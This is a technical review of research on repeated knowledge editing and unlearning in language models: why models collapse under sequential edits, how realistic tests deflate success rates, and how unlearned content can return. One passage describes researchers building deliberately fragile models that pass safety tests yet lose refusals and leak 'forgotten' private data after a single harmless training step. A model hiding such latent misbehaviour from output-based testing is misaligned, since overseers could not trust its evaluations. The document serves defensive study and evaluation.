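In tests on Llama-3-8B, PRUNE, RECT and two similar methods all delayed the collapse caused by a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit, but by no more than a few hundred edits. Stronger trimming also made the model less likely to learn the new facts. These results are evidence from intervention, not just correlation, that restraining each change after the fact helps, though far less than taking earlier edits into account from the start.

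### REVIVE and the dominant directions

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that editing fails when it damages the dominant directions of the weight matrices. They ran three experiments on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B.

They first rebuilt the matrices from only their strongest channels. The channels that hold the top 5% of the total strength recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four GLUE tasks. Guessing can earn marks on such tasks, so the figure overstates the ability that remained, but it suggests that a few strong channels account for much of the model's performance.

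They then divided the channels into ten groups, from strongest to weakest, each with a tenth of the total strength. They added a random change of the same overall size to each group in turn. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced the scores, while changes to the weakest three had little effect. Because the overall size was constant, this intervention shows that the location of a change matters. However, the strongest groups contain fewer channels, so the same total change alters each channel more, and part of the effect may come from this concentration.

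In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 real edits from CounterFact, in 20 rounds of 100, and compared the dominant part of the edited matrix with that of the original. Individual dominant directions gradually turned until they were almost at right angles to their starting positions. Editing success and general ability fell rapidly after round 10 and were almost gone by round 20.

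These measurements establish a correlation, but the timing does not match perfectly, because the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already doing badly. The rotation may also result partly from the size of the accumulated change. If that change becomes stronger than the original matrix's strongest channel, it will largely determine the dominant direction of the edited matrix, even if the original channel is still there.

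REVIVE, the remedy, filters each weight change before applying it. The filter describes the change as a grid of numbers, one for each pairing of an original input direction with an original output direction. It sets a number to zero if either direction belongs to the dominant group. For example, suppose a matrix has one dominant and one weak channel, and an editor proposes the change

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

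with the dominant directions in the first row and column. REVIVE keeps only the 1.0. The original matrix then treats an input along its dominant direction exactly as before, however many edits follow. The new fact loses whatever part of its change ran through the dominant channel, so it may fit less well.

Zhang and colleagues combined the filter with several existing editors and made 10,000 edits in 100 rounds. On ZsRE, MEMIT alone degraded rapidly, but MEMIT with REVIVE inserted 83.45% of the facts into Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also report good results in runs of up to 20,000 edits. These results are much stronger than the few hundred extra edits that Liu and colleagues gained from trimming, but the two studies do not conflict, because a run of 100 rounds changes the weights only 100 times, while Liu and colleagues changed them after every fact.

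The filter's success supports the diagnosis, but removing part of a change both redirects it and makes it smaller, and the smaller size may explain some of the benefit. Comparing REVIVE with a filter that removes an equally large part chosen at random could separate the two effects.

### Lifelong normalisation

Some recent editors keep working over much longer series of edits, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to a component they call lifelong normalisation, which UltraEdit and RLEdit both use. For each new fact, such an editor calculates how the layer's output should shift to make the new answer more probable. It tracks the average shift over all edits so far and how much the shifts vary. It subtracts the average from each new shift, divides the result by the usual variation, and then solves for a weight change with a penalty on size.

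Subtracting the average removes the push that all edits share, which would otherwise build up in the weights with each edit. Dividing by the variation puts the movements on a common scale, which helps keep the changes similar in size even if the typical size of the movements drifts during editing.

Ma and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the leftover shared push shrinks as the running average becomes more accurate, and that the expected squared size of each weight change never exceeds a fixed bound. They also prove that changes made at different steps become nearly orthogonal (at right angles) if the facts are unrelated. Orthogonal changes interfere little because neither has a component along the other.

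The proof depends on two demanding assumptions. The facts must come independently from one unchanging source, and the average and variation that the editor tracks must drift ever more slowly as editing continues. Slow drift is partly a result of small, well-behaved changes. Ma and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which accurate estimates keep the changes restrained, which in turn keeps the estimates accurate. The proof shows that the loop is consistent once it is running, but not that every editing run will enter it. In several models the running estimates did settle down, as the second assumption requires, although the true values behind them can't be observed.

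Measurements during 20,000 ZsRE edits agree with the prediction. In GPT-J, UltraEdit's consecutive changes stayed nearly perpendicular to each other, while those from ordinary fine-tuning did not. In Llama-3-8B, the normalising editors kept the size of each change bounded, but AlphaEdit's changes grew steadily.

When Ma and colleagues removed the normalisation, Mistral-7B scored almost exactly the same as the unedited model, for example 39.13% against 39.14% for the new facts. They describe this as a collapse, but the raw movements were so small that, at the chosen learning rate, they left the weights practically unchanged. The experiment shows that the editor needs normalisation to work at that learning rate. Testing whether normalisation prevents damage would require increasing the learning rate without it until the edits took effect.

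Normalisation isn't enough either. MEND and a related method, MALMEN, also use it, and both failed in most of the long runs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the methods' trained networks, which no longer suit the language model once its weights have changed. Liu and colleagues reported MEND results for three models, and in all three it scored zero on every measure after 300 single edits. This agrees with the studies in which MEND ruined models early, and makes the finding of 1,000 harmless MEND edits look more like an exception.

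### Earlier edits that help later ones

Ma and colleagues applied the second half of a long series of edits both to a model that had already received the first half and to an unedited model. With normalising editors, the later edits worked better on the model that had already been edited. This is surprising because technical debt, in the strict sense, would make new corrections harder.

The explanation lies in the editor's records rather than in the model. Each edit improves the recorded estimates of the average and the variation, so later changes fit better. Ma and colleagues used this to design StableEdit, which begins with 2,000 practice edits, or 20,000 before very long runs, and also allows for correlations among the numbers it normalises. Practising on medical facts instead of facts similar to the later edits changed the scores by an average of only 0.43 points, which suggests that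 the practice edits are useful mainly for setting up the records. A developer could presumably get the same benefit on a fresh copy of the model by keeping the records and discarding the edits.

RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit all kept fairly steady scores on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through two million edits, applied 100 at a time. They also largely preserved Llama-3-8B's performance on five GLUE tasks over 30,000 edits. But on Qwen2.5-7B, UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, while StableEdit's held up much better.

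After 500,000 edits with StableEdit, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 53.8% of questions unrelated to the edits, compared with 38.9% before editing. The model had probably learned from the edits to answer in the short form that the test expects. This improvement could hide the loss of some answers that the model used to get right, so the higher score does not show that unrelated knowledge stayed intact.

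### Whether size and direction are rival explanations

The two explanations overlap because the size of an accumulated change depends on the directions of the individual changes. Ten thousand equal changes in the same direction move the matrix 10,000 times as far as one change does. If the changes are all at right angles to each other, they move it only 100 times as far, by Pythagoras's theorem.

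Ma and colleagues limit each change and show that changes from unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. The total change can still grow with the square root of the number of steps, or tenfold between 100 and 10,000 steps. This bound grows much more slowly than the linear bound for history-agnostic editing, but it is weaker than the constant bound for batch-equivalent editing. Near-orthogonality therefore slows the drift, but it isn't enough to prove that the drift stops.

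There is fairly good evidence that the direction of a change matters independently of its size, because Zhang and colleagues held the size constant and varied only the location of the change. Testing whether size matters independently of direction would require scaling one accumulated change up or down without altering its direction. The norm curves from Liu and colleagues show that the norm and the loss of ability rise together, and that a better editing rule reduces both, but they don't isolate the effect of size because switching rules alters size and direction together.

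REVIVE protects the original dominant directions exactly but does not limit changes elsewhere, so by the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, MEMIT with REVIVE still has a linear growth bound. The model was nevertheless still usable after 10,000 edits in 100 rounds. This suggests that a model can stay usable for some time with only a weak bound on the size of the changes, provided they stay away from the most sensitive directions. How long depends on what the weaker directions do. The model does use them, even if only for rarer tasks that four GLUE tests may not cover.

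## Tests of edited models under realistic conditions

Most published success rates for model edits come from tests in which the model gets help that no user could give. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this help inflates the scores. They edited Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and built a collection of edits, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three public question sets, one of which consists of real Google searches. They used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, so every QAEdit edit corrected an error.

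### Tests that supply part of the answer

The usual test of an edited model applies teacher forcing, which means that the tester adds the correct word to the text after each prediction, whatever the model predicted. In ordinary use, the model continues from the words it has produced. Suppose an edit should make the model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, and treat each word as one token. If the model begins with "Albert", the tester replaces this with "Wilhelm", and the model may then correctly predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen". If it does, it scores two thirds, because the score is the share of matching tokens, although a user would have received a name beginning with "Albert".

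The tester also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". After the cut, only "April 1st" remains, which counts as correct. Finally, the usual test repeats the exact question used for the edit, with no instruction before it.

Yang and colleagues removed these aids in controlled comparisons, making single edits to Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the tokens of the new answer. WISE puts its edits into a copy of some of the weights and sends each question to either the copy or the original.

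| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME (corrected) | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

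The last change reduced success the most for every method except GRACE. GRACE had already lost more than half its success when an instruction was added before the question, which fits its weakness with rewordings. The share of the loss attributed to each aid depends on the order in which the aids are removed. Without an instruction, teacher forcing made no difference to FT-M's success, but letting the model decide when to stop cut it from 100% to 20.2%.

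Editing may not have caused all of the extra text. The versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B used here are base models, which tend to keep generating text after an answer. Some outputs also just repeated the correct name. The last row therefore understates how often editing added the new fact to the model, but it fairly describes what a user would see.

Across all the methods and models, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. (The 38.5% in Yang and colleagues' summary is for the Llama-2 chat model alone.) Success also fell on the older collections, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. QAEdit's harder questions therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

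### A thousand edits in succession

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. The results for the Llama-2 chat model were typical:

| Llama-2-7B chat after 1,000 edits | Success, usual test | Success, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 80.2% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 37.0% | 1.5% | 100% |
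| ROME (corrected) | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success in the realistic test averaged 9.3% across the three models. The study describes this average as excluding FT-M, but its figures give 9.3% only with FT-M included, and about 3% without it.

FT-M averaged 40.5%, but Llama-3-8B kept only 0.4% of its unrelated answers after FT-M's edits. GRACE preserved all of them but inserted almost nothing. GRACE's 100% score suggests that this measure, unlike the locality figures for batch-equivalent editing, compares answers with those of the unedited model, so low scores here indicate lost answers.

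On Llama-3-8B, no batch size raised any method's success rate above 30%. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 facts in one batch, and FT-M did best with one fact at a time.

A smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues is relevant to technical debt in the strict sense. They used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as more batches were added. Later batches also worked less well from the start, so new corrections were becoming harder to make. Lin and colleagues had found that MEMIT could still insert new facts into a ruined model, and stricter scoring may explain the difference. The evidence is thin, though, because each batch has only 20 questions, so a single answer changes its score by five percentage points.

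The study tested six methods, all from 2024 or earlier. It did not test AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent editing or the normalising editors, so its results don't show how much of their reported success would remain under free generation.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

QAEdit's questions are realistic, but they are not ordered by when the facts changed. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, took their edits from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Norway, capital, Oslo. They compared successive copies of the database from February to July 2024 and extracted every new or changed fact. They discarded ambiguous entries, such as relations with several correct objects, and used a language model to turn the rest into questions. The result, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035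 questions in eight consecutive sets, each covering between ten days and a month. Unedited models answered about 82% of the questions incorrectly.

For each change, Thede and colleagues also prepared a reworded question, a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and a question about a similar fact that should stay the same. Some changes could be combined into a two-step question. For example, one new entry recorded that podcasts are named after the iPod and another that Apple makes the iPod, so a model with both facts should be able to say which company makes the device podcasts are named after.

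WikiBigEdit tests the addition of obscure facts as well as the replacement of outdated ones, because a change in its source database does not always reflect a change in the world. For example, one question is about who supervised the studies of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century.

Thede and colleagues applied the updates to five models with seven or eight billion weights. In Llama-2-7B, both versions of ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell steadily and returned to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates.

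Retrieval worked much better. The system stored every new question and answer in a searchable memory. For each incoming question, it found the two closest entries and gave them to the model with the question. It answered the original questions almost perfectly, since they were in the memory word for word. It correctly answered 78.6% of the reworded questions and 66.2% of those in a character's voice. By the end, answering a question took at most twice as long as without retrieval.

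Retrieval hardly helped with two-step questions because the question does not mention the iPod, so the search has little to match. The system found both necessary facts in only 10% of cases. Even when it found both, the models rarely combined them.

Accumulated edits also harmed retrieval, although no weights changed. As new sets of facts entered the memory, the success rate on reworded questions from earlier sets fell, because more irrelevant entries could be retrieved instead of the right ones. A developer can undo this damage by deleting entries or improving the search.

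To compare editing with further training, Thede and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on each set of facts in turn. The adapter learned new facts well for about 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to or below the unedited model's level, especially on unrelated facts and two-step questions. They then blended each newly trained adapter with the previous one. The blended adapter learned less at first, but it overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot very little. Training on new facts sometimes improved answers about old ones. Blending probably helps by limiting how far each round of training can move the weights.

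Both forms of LoRA did better than the editing methods with the same compute per answer. LoRA was trained in eight rounds, each on tens of thousands of facts, whereas the editing methods appear to have made a far longer series of separate changes. Part of LoRA's advantage may come from having fewer rounds.

The conclusion that editing methods are unsuitable at this scale is also out of date, because StableEdit later kept working through 500,000 edits from the same collection. WikiBigEdit's results for ROME, MEMIT and WISE are still valid, but those methods are no longer the best editors.

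### Reasoning and knowledge after thousands of edits

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the general ability of Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over up to 3,000 sequential edits, using six benchmarks that included MMLU and GSM8K. Scores held up throughout with the paper's own method, also called SCAN. With MEMIT and RECT, accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000 edits.

SCAN uses a transcoder, an additional network trained to imitate one of the model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each edit, SCAN traces which features contributed to the old answer, keeps those active at the end of the subject's name, and trains new outputs for them, which it stores separately. When a later prompt activates a similar enough set of features, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old outputs to the model's signals;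 otherwise, the model runs as before.

Because this design never changes the original weights, and an arithmetic problem will seldom activate the features of an edited fact, stable benchmark scores are expected. They are not evidence that a model's weights can be edited 3,000 times without degrading the model.

MEMIT's collapse also depends partly on its settings. Liu and colleagues let MEMIT change a signal by up to four times its original size, whereas Meng and colleagues had set the limit at three quarters of the original size for GPT-J. The looser limit may have made the collapse happen sooner.

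LightEdit leaves the model's weights unchanged in a simpler way. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store each edit as a sentence. For each question, LightEdit retrieves the five closest sentences, and a small classifier selects any that are relevant. If there are any, LightEdit adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the token that would begin the old answer. Otherwise, the unedited model answers as it normally would.

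After 1,000 edits with LightEdit, an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model gave 95.4% of the new ZsRE answers and kept 99.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. Without LightEdit's classifier, the model kept only 46.1% of its unrelated answers, because irrelevant sentences entered the prompt.

Jung and colleagues also compared general ability after editing. They do not state in the main text how many edits the models had received for these scores, though their main experiment used 1,000. The LTE method in the table first trains the model to follow retrieved corrections.

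| Llama-3, eight billion weights | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA (open questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| LightEdit | 68.0 | 51.8 |
| LTE | 61.7 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 55.2 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| MEMIT | 23.5 | 0.1 |

The fine-tuned model lost a seemingly moderate 13 points on MMLU but could hardly answer an open question. The contrast was even greater with LTE. A developer who monitored only multiple-choice scores would have missed most of the problem. Part of the drop on TriviaQA may reflect a changed style of answering rather than lost knowledge, but either would serve users badly.

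### Damage that tests of outputs cannot rule out

A model that passes every test today may still behave badly after its next update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of unwanted answers. They prove, under mild mathematical conditions, that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee that it will stay aligned after further training. This is because models with very different weights can produce identical outputs, which makes them indistinguishable in output tests, but respond differently to the same training.

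Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in real language models. They deliberately built fragile versions of two models, with three and seven billion weights, that passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy. They then trained these versions for a single step on 32 harmless examples of following instructions. The fragile version of the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, responded safely to 95.4% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench set before the step and 8.5% afterwards. In the privacy test, the fragile models initially revealed none of the information they were supposed to have forgotten. After the step, they revealed all of it.

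The ordinary versions of both models stayed largely stable after the same step. This result is as relevant to routine patching as the failures are, because the fragility came from how the researchers built the models. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training commonly produces such fragility, and they leave open whether milder forms, such as a failure after several harmless updates, arise naturally.

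Ordinary editing has had a comparable effect on general ability. Gupta and colleagues' long MEMIT sequences ended in collapse at an edit that was harmless when applied first, and GPT-J's GLUE scores showed no sign of it beforehand. Neither experiment shows whether a series of safety patches can weaken refusals in this way.

### A battery that would reveal accumulation

A developer can look for accumulated damage by running the same six tests on the released model and again after every few patches.

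| Test | Procedure | Sign of accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Old fixes | Repeat the prompts behind every earlier patch, along with new rewordings | Older patches fail more often than recent ones |
| Unrelated facts | Ask questions that the released model answered correctly, including some about closely related subjects | More answers change with each patch |
| Free generation | Let the model write whole answers and stop by itself | Correct openings followed by repetition or contradiction |
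| Long reasoning | Set problems with dozens of steps that depend on one another | Completed solutions become rarer |
| Refusals | Send harmful requests, old attacks, and harmless requests that resemble them | Refusals disappear, or spread to harmless requests |
| One further update | Apply the same new patch to copies of the patched and released models, then repeat the other tests | The patched copy loses more, or is harder to correct |

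To tell whether sequential patching caused a decline, the developer also needs a second model, trained once from the release checkpoint on all the same corrections. If both models decline equally, the corrections themselves are the cause. If only the sequentially patched model declines, the damage comes from building each patch on the last.

The tests must be large enough to detect gradual losses. If the true score is 70%, chance typically shifts the result by about three percentage points with 200 questions and about one point with 2,000. Asking the same questions every time also helps, because the developer can then count the answers that changed from right to wrong. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, so the developer can use it to check for signs of damage between full runs.

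Small losses in accuracy are easier to detect on problems that require many reasoning steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, solves a 50-step problem about 61% of the time. If its accuracy per step drops to 98%, it solves the problem only about 36% of the time. A test of single steps would need more than a thousand questions to detect the same change reliably. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so the stable GSM8K scores in the SCAN experiments don't show whether editing harms longer reasoning.

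Refusals need a separate test because benchmarks of truthfulness or hateful text do not include dangerous requests. The test should include new wordings of known attacks, since a patch may have taught the model to refuse only the published version.

The trial update should use several kinds of data, each on a separate copy. The fragile Llama model of Bakman and colleagues still gave safe responses to 92.3% of the AdvBench requests after a training step on mathematics problems, so a developer who tried only mathematics would have judged it sound. Such a trial can reveal a weakness but can't prove that every future update will be safe. The developer can also measure technical debt directly by recording how much training each copy needs before the new patch works and how much other behaviour changes.

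## Experiments on repeated unlearning

Unlearning is closer to safety repair than fact editing is. A fact edit replaces one short answer with another, whereas unlearning has to stop a model from producing private, copyrighted or dangerous content however a user asks for it. Removal requests also arrive throughout a model's life. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who releases a model, receives removal requests from people who suspect it was trained on their data, and then releases an updated version. European data protection law gives individuals a right to erasure under certain conditions, so a developer may not be allowed to wait for the next model.

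Safety patching still differs from unlearning, because a safety patch usually teaches a model to refuse some requests while answering harmless ones that resemble them. Ren and colleagues distinguish between unlearning methods that try to remove knowledge from the weights and methods that only suppress it in the output, and suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. The experiments on repeated unlearning mostly test removal, on models with at most 14 billion weights. Most of the removed content is news articles, novels and invented biographies.

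### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making each next token of an example less probable. A probability can always shrink further, so the procedure keeps changing the weights until the developer stops it. A popular variant, NPO (negative preference optimization), makes smaller changes as the model moves away from the content. With either method, developers usually also train the model on a retain set, which contains examples it should still handle well.

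The other common method trains a copy of the model further on the content to be removed, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the weights after the extra training. Their difference is called a task vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. If the extra training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the new weight is 0.84. The extra training slows down as the copy learns the content, so this method is less likely to diverge than gradient ascent. It can still change weights that other abilities depend on.

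### Five requests in sequence and separately

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a series of unlearning requests can harm a model in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. In accumulative decline, each request reduces the model's general ability a little, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, earlier requests make later ones more damaging. Requests often concern similar material, so unlearning one person's data may partly erase another's. If the developer then unlearns the second person's data at full strength, the model changes more than necessary.

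They tested this on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, using five unlearning requests that covered four authors each. They unlearned the five groups one after another, using NPO with a retain set. Before each later group's turn, the model already gave that group's correct answers a much lower probability than it had at the start. They also unlearned each group separately from the original model, adjusting the learning rate (the size of the training steps) until the model's answers lost about as much of the correct text as they had in the sequence. The model's ability still fell more in the sequence, and the difference grew with each request.

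This comparison is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it does not fully equalise the forgetting, because the researchers matched the two procedures by how many words the output shared with the correct answer. Two models can score the same on that measure even if unlearning made the correct answer far less probable in one and did more damage to its other abilities.

The full results for Phi-1.5, a small open model, show how the losses developed. Utility combines several scores on material the model should have kept.

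| Method | Utility before | After request 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.524 | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 |
| Task vector | 0.524 | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

With NPO, the model kept 92%, 93%, 85%, 81% and 60% of its remaining utility through five successive unlearning requests. The losses grew even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request. Utility is a harmonic mean, which drops steeply when any one component approaches zero, so a single low score may explain part of the last drop.

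If overlap between requests causes the cascade, unrelated requests should do less harm. A further experiment alternated between unlearning news articles and Harry Potter books. Switching from news to a book reduced the model's ability less than unlearning two books in a row, and with the older methods, ability fell sharply at the next news request. This fits the explanation, although the second news request also came later in the sequence, when the model was already more damaged.

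### A proof for a much simpler model

Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a version of the cascade for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. When gradient ascent unlearns an example that this model classifies correctly with probability $p$, the step size is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.1 at a probability of 90%. If an earlier request has lowered the probability to 60%, the factor is 0.4, so the first step is four times as large. Each step lowers the probability, which makes the next step larger.

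The proposition compares two ways of unlearning a dataset of $n$ examples in $T$ steps, either directly or after a related dataset. It states that

$$\lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{sequence}} \rVert_{X^TX} > \lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{direct}} \rVert_{X^TX} + TC\sqrt{n}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights while unlearning that dataset, the rows of $X$ are its examples, and $C$ is a positive constant. The extra change therefore grows with the number of steps.

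The result has limited bearing on language models. Its measure of change, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_{X^TX}$, equals the size of $X\Delta\theta$, which is how far the model's scores move on the data being unlearned, so it does not measure damage to anything else. The proof also gives both procedures the same number of steps, whereas a developer could stop early when the content is already half forgotten. It requires each example to overlap mainly with one counterpart in the other dataset, and its model has a single layer. The proposition provides a plausible mechanism for over-unlearning, but the evidence that language models lose ability this way comes from the experiments.

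### What ALKN changes

Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose a remedy, ALKN, which also subtracts task vectors but trains them differently. To counter the cascade, it weights each token of the content by the probability that the model still assigns to it. A token with a probability near 100% gets a weight of 0.5, one at 80% gets 0.12, and one at 50% gets less than 0.01, so ALKN hardly trains on material that the model has already partly forgotten.

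To limit accumulative decline, ALKN starts each request by training all the weights and gradually narrows to 30% of them. It prioritizes weights that earlier requests did not use and those it can change with what should be little harm to performance on the retain set. It also uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests altered substantially.

After five requests, Phi-1.5 kept 87% of its original utility with ALKN and had forgotten about as much of the removed text as with NPO. Turning off token weighting lowered final utility from 0.453 to 0.335 and overlap with the removed text from 0.33 to 0.23. The model forgot more than it needed to and also lost ability, as cascading degradation predicts.

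In its summary claims, the paper overstates how well ALKN preserves utility. It reports a loss of less than 0.06 over the five requests, but the loss from the original model is 0.07. The smaller figure matches only if the loss is measured from the model after the first request. The paper also claims that ALKN retains over 95% of utility, which is inconsistent with both these results and those for the Harry Potter books. After three books, Llama-2-7B's score for completing general text had fallen from 0.764 to 0.562 with ALKN, a loss of about a quarter. NPO with a retain set did far worse, reducing the score to zero.

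### What twenty requests would cost

ALKN's 87% after five requests corresponds to keeping an average of about 97% per request. If every request kept exactly 97% of the ability that remained, 20 requests would leave

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

or about 54% of the original. A cost that looks negligible for one request would thus remove nearly half of the model's measured ability.

The constant percentage is an assumption, and none of the rows in the table above follows it closely. It would be reasonable if requests were similar in size, did not interact, and always damaged the same fraction of what was left. With cascading degradation, the percentage lost rises with each request. Protective methods may make it fall, as with ALKN, where the model lost only about 1% on each of the last two requests. The next table starts from a 3% loss in each case and varies only how that loss changes.

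| Percentage lost per request | Left after 5 | Left after 10 | Left after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 3% and shrinks by a tenth each time | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| Stays at 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| Starts at 3% and grows by a tenth each time | 83% | 61% | 16% |

After five requests, the three cases differ by only five percentage points, which a noisy test could easily miss. After 20, the model is usable in one case, badly weakened in another and ruined in the third. Experiments with five requests therefore can't support a forecast for a model that receives hundreds.

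### Three hundred requests with FIT

The longest sequences come from *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), first posted in January. The researchers first applied plain gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B. A single round had little effect, but within 25 requests accuracy had fallen rapidly on both the content to be forgotten and the content to be retained. The low accuracy on forgotten content therefore reflected general failure rather than precise removal. Plain gradient ascent is the least protected method, because it has no retain set to preserve other abilities.

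For the main experiments, they had GPT-4o write 600 records of invented personal details, imitation copyrighted works, and harmful text such as rumours and hate speech. They trained the models on all 600 records, then unlearned 300 records one at a time. They also trained a reference model on only the records that should remain. Forget degree measures how closely the unlearned model matches this reference on the removed records, and retain utility measures the same for the remaining records. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that performs 30% above or below the reference scores 0.7, so destroying the model does not count as successful forgetting.

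Their own method, FIT, first discards passages that repeat earlier requests, unless leaving a passage out would noticeably change the model's error on the request. It then measures how sensitive the model is to the remaining text and uses the result to choose a gentler or harsher unlearning method. Finally, it changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text. The comparison below includes O³, which freezes the original model and puts all deletions into a small LoRA adapter. O³ uses the adapter only when a detector finds that a question is close enough to the removed content.

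| Llama-3-8B | Forget degree, 60 requests | Forget degree, 300 requests | Retain utility, 60 requests | Retain utility, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing retained answers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
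| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.63 | not given | not given |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Losing 3% per request would leave about 0.01% after 300 requests, so these models clearly lost much less each time. One reason is that a request here is a single record, while each of ALKN's TOFU requests covered four authors and dozens of questions. The number of requests alone is a poor predictor of damage. FIT's retain utility fell to 0.71 by the 120th request and then stayed almost level to the end, whereas ALKN's continued to decline.

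General ability held up well on Llama-3-8B, but less well on Qwen3-14B. With FIT, Qwen3-14B scored 79.2% on MMLU, compared with 80.0% for the reference model, but its score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, fell from 84.8% to 74.3%. ALKN had nearly the same GSM8K score, so the loss was not specific to FIT.

Xu and colleagues removed each part of FIT in turn. Removing the filter for repeated passages lowered retain utility after 300 requests on Llama-3-8B from 0.71 to 0.63. Removing the choice among unlearning methods lowered it to 0.07, and the arithmetic score fell to 14%. Repeated content causes some of the damage, but applying the wrong strength of unlearning to hundreds of requests causes far more.

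### Whether removed content returns

A model that no longer produces some content may still hold it in a form that a later change can restore. For a developer who keeps patching, an ordinary update could therefore cause a regression. Xu and colleagues tested this by training the unlearned Llama-3-8B models further on retained records, unrelated data, or a mixture of the two. They left out the removed records, reasoning that an attacker would not normally have them. They also compressed the weights to four bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, because rounding can cancel small changes to the weights and bring back the old behaviour.

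FIT had the highest forget degree after compression and after training on the mixture, and was competitive in the other two tests. Models that gradient ascent had ruined stayed near zero throughout. These tests are milder than some real situations. Someone trying to recover a copyrighted book may well own a copy, and even a few of the removed passages could make relearning easier. The tests also do not cover the deliberately fragile models of Bakman and colleagues, which, after one harmless training step, revealed everything they had supposedly forgotten.

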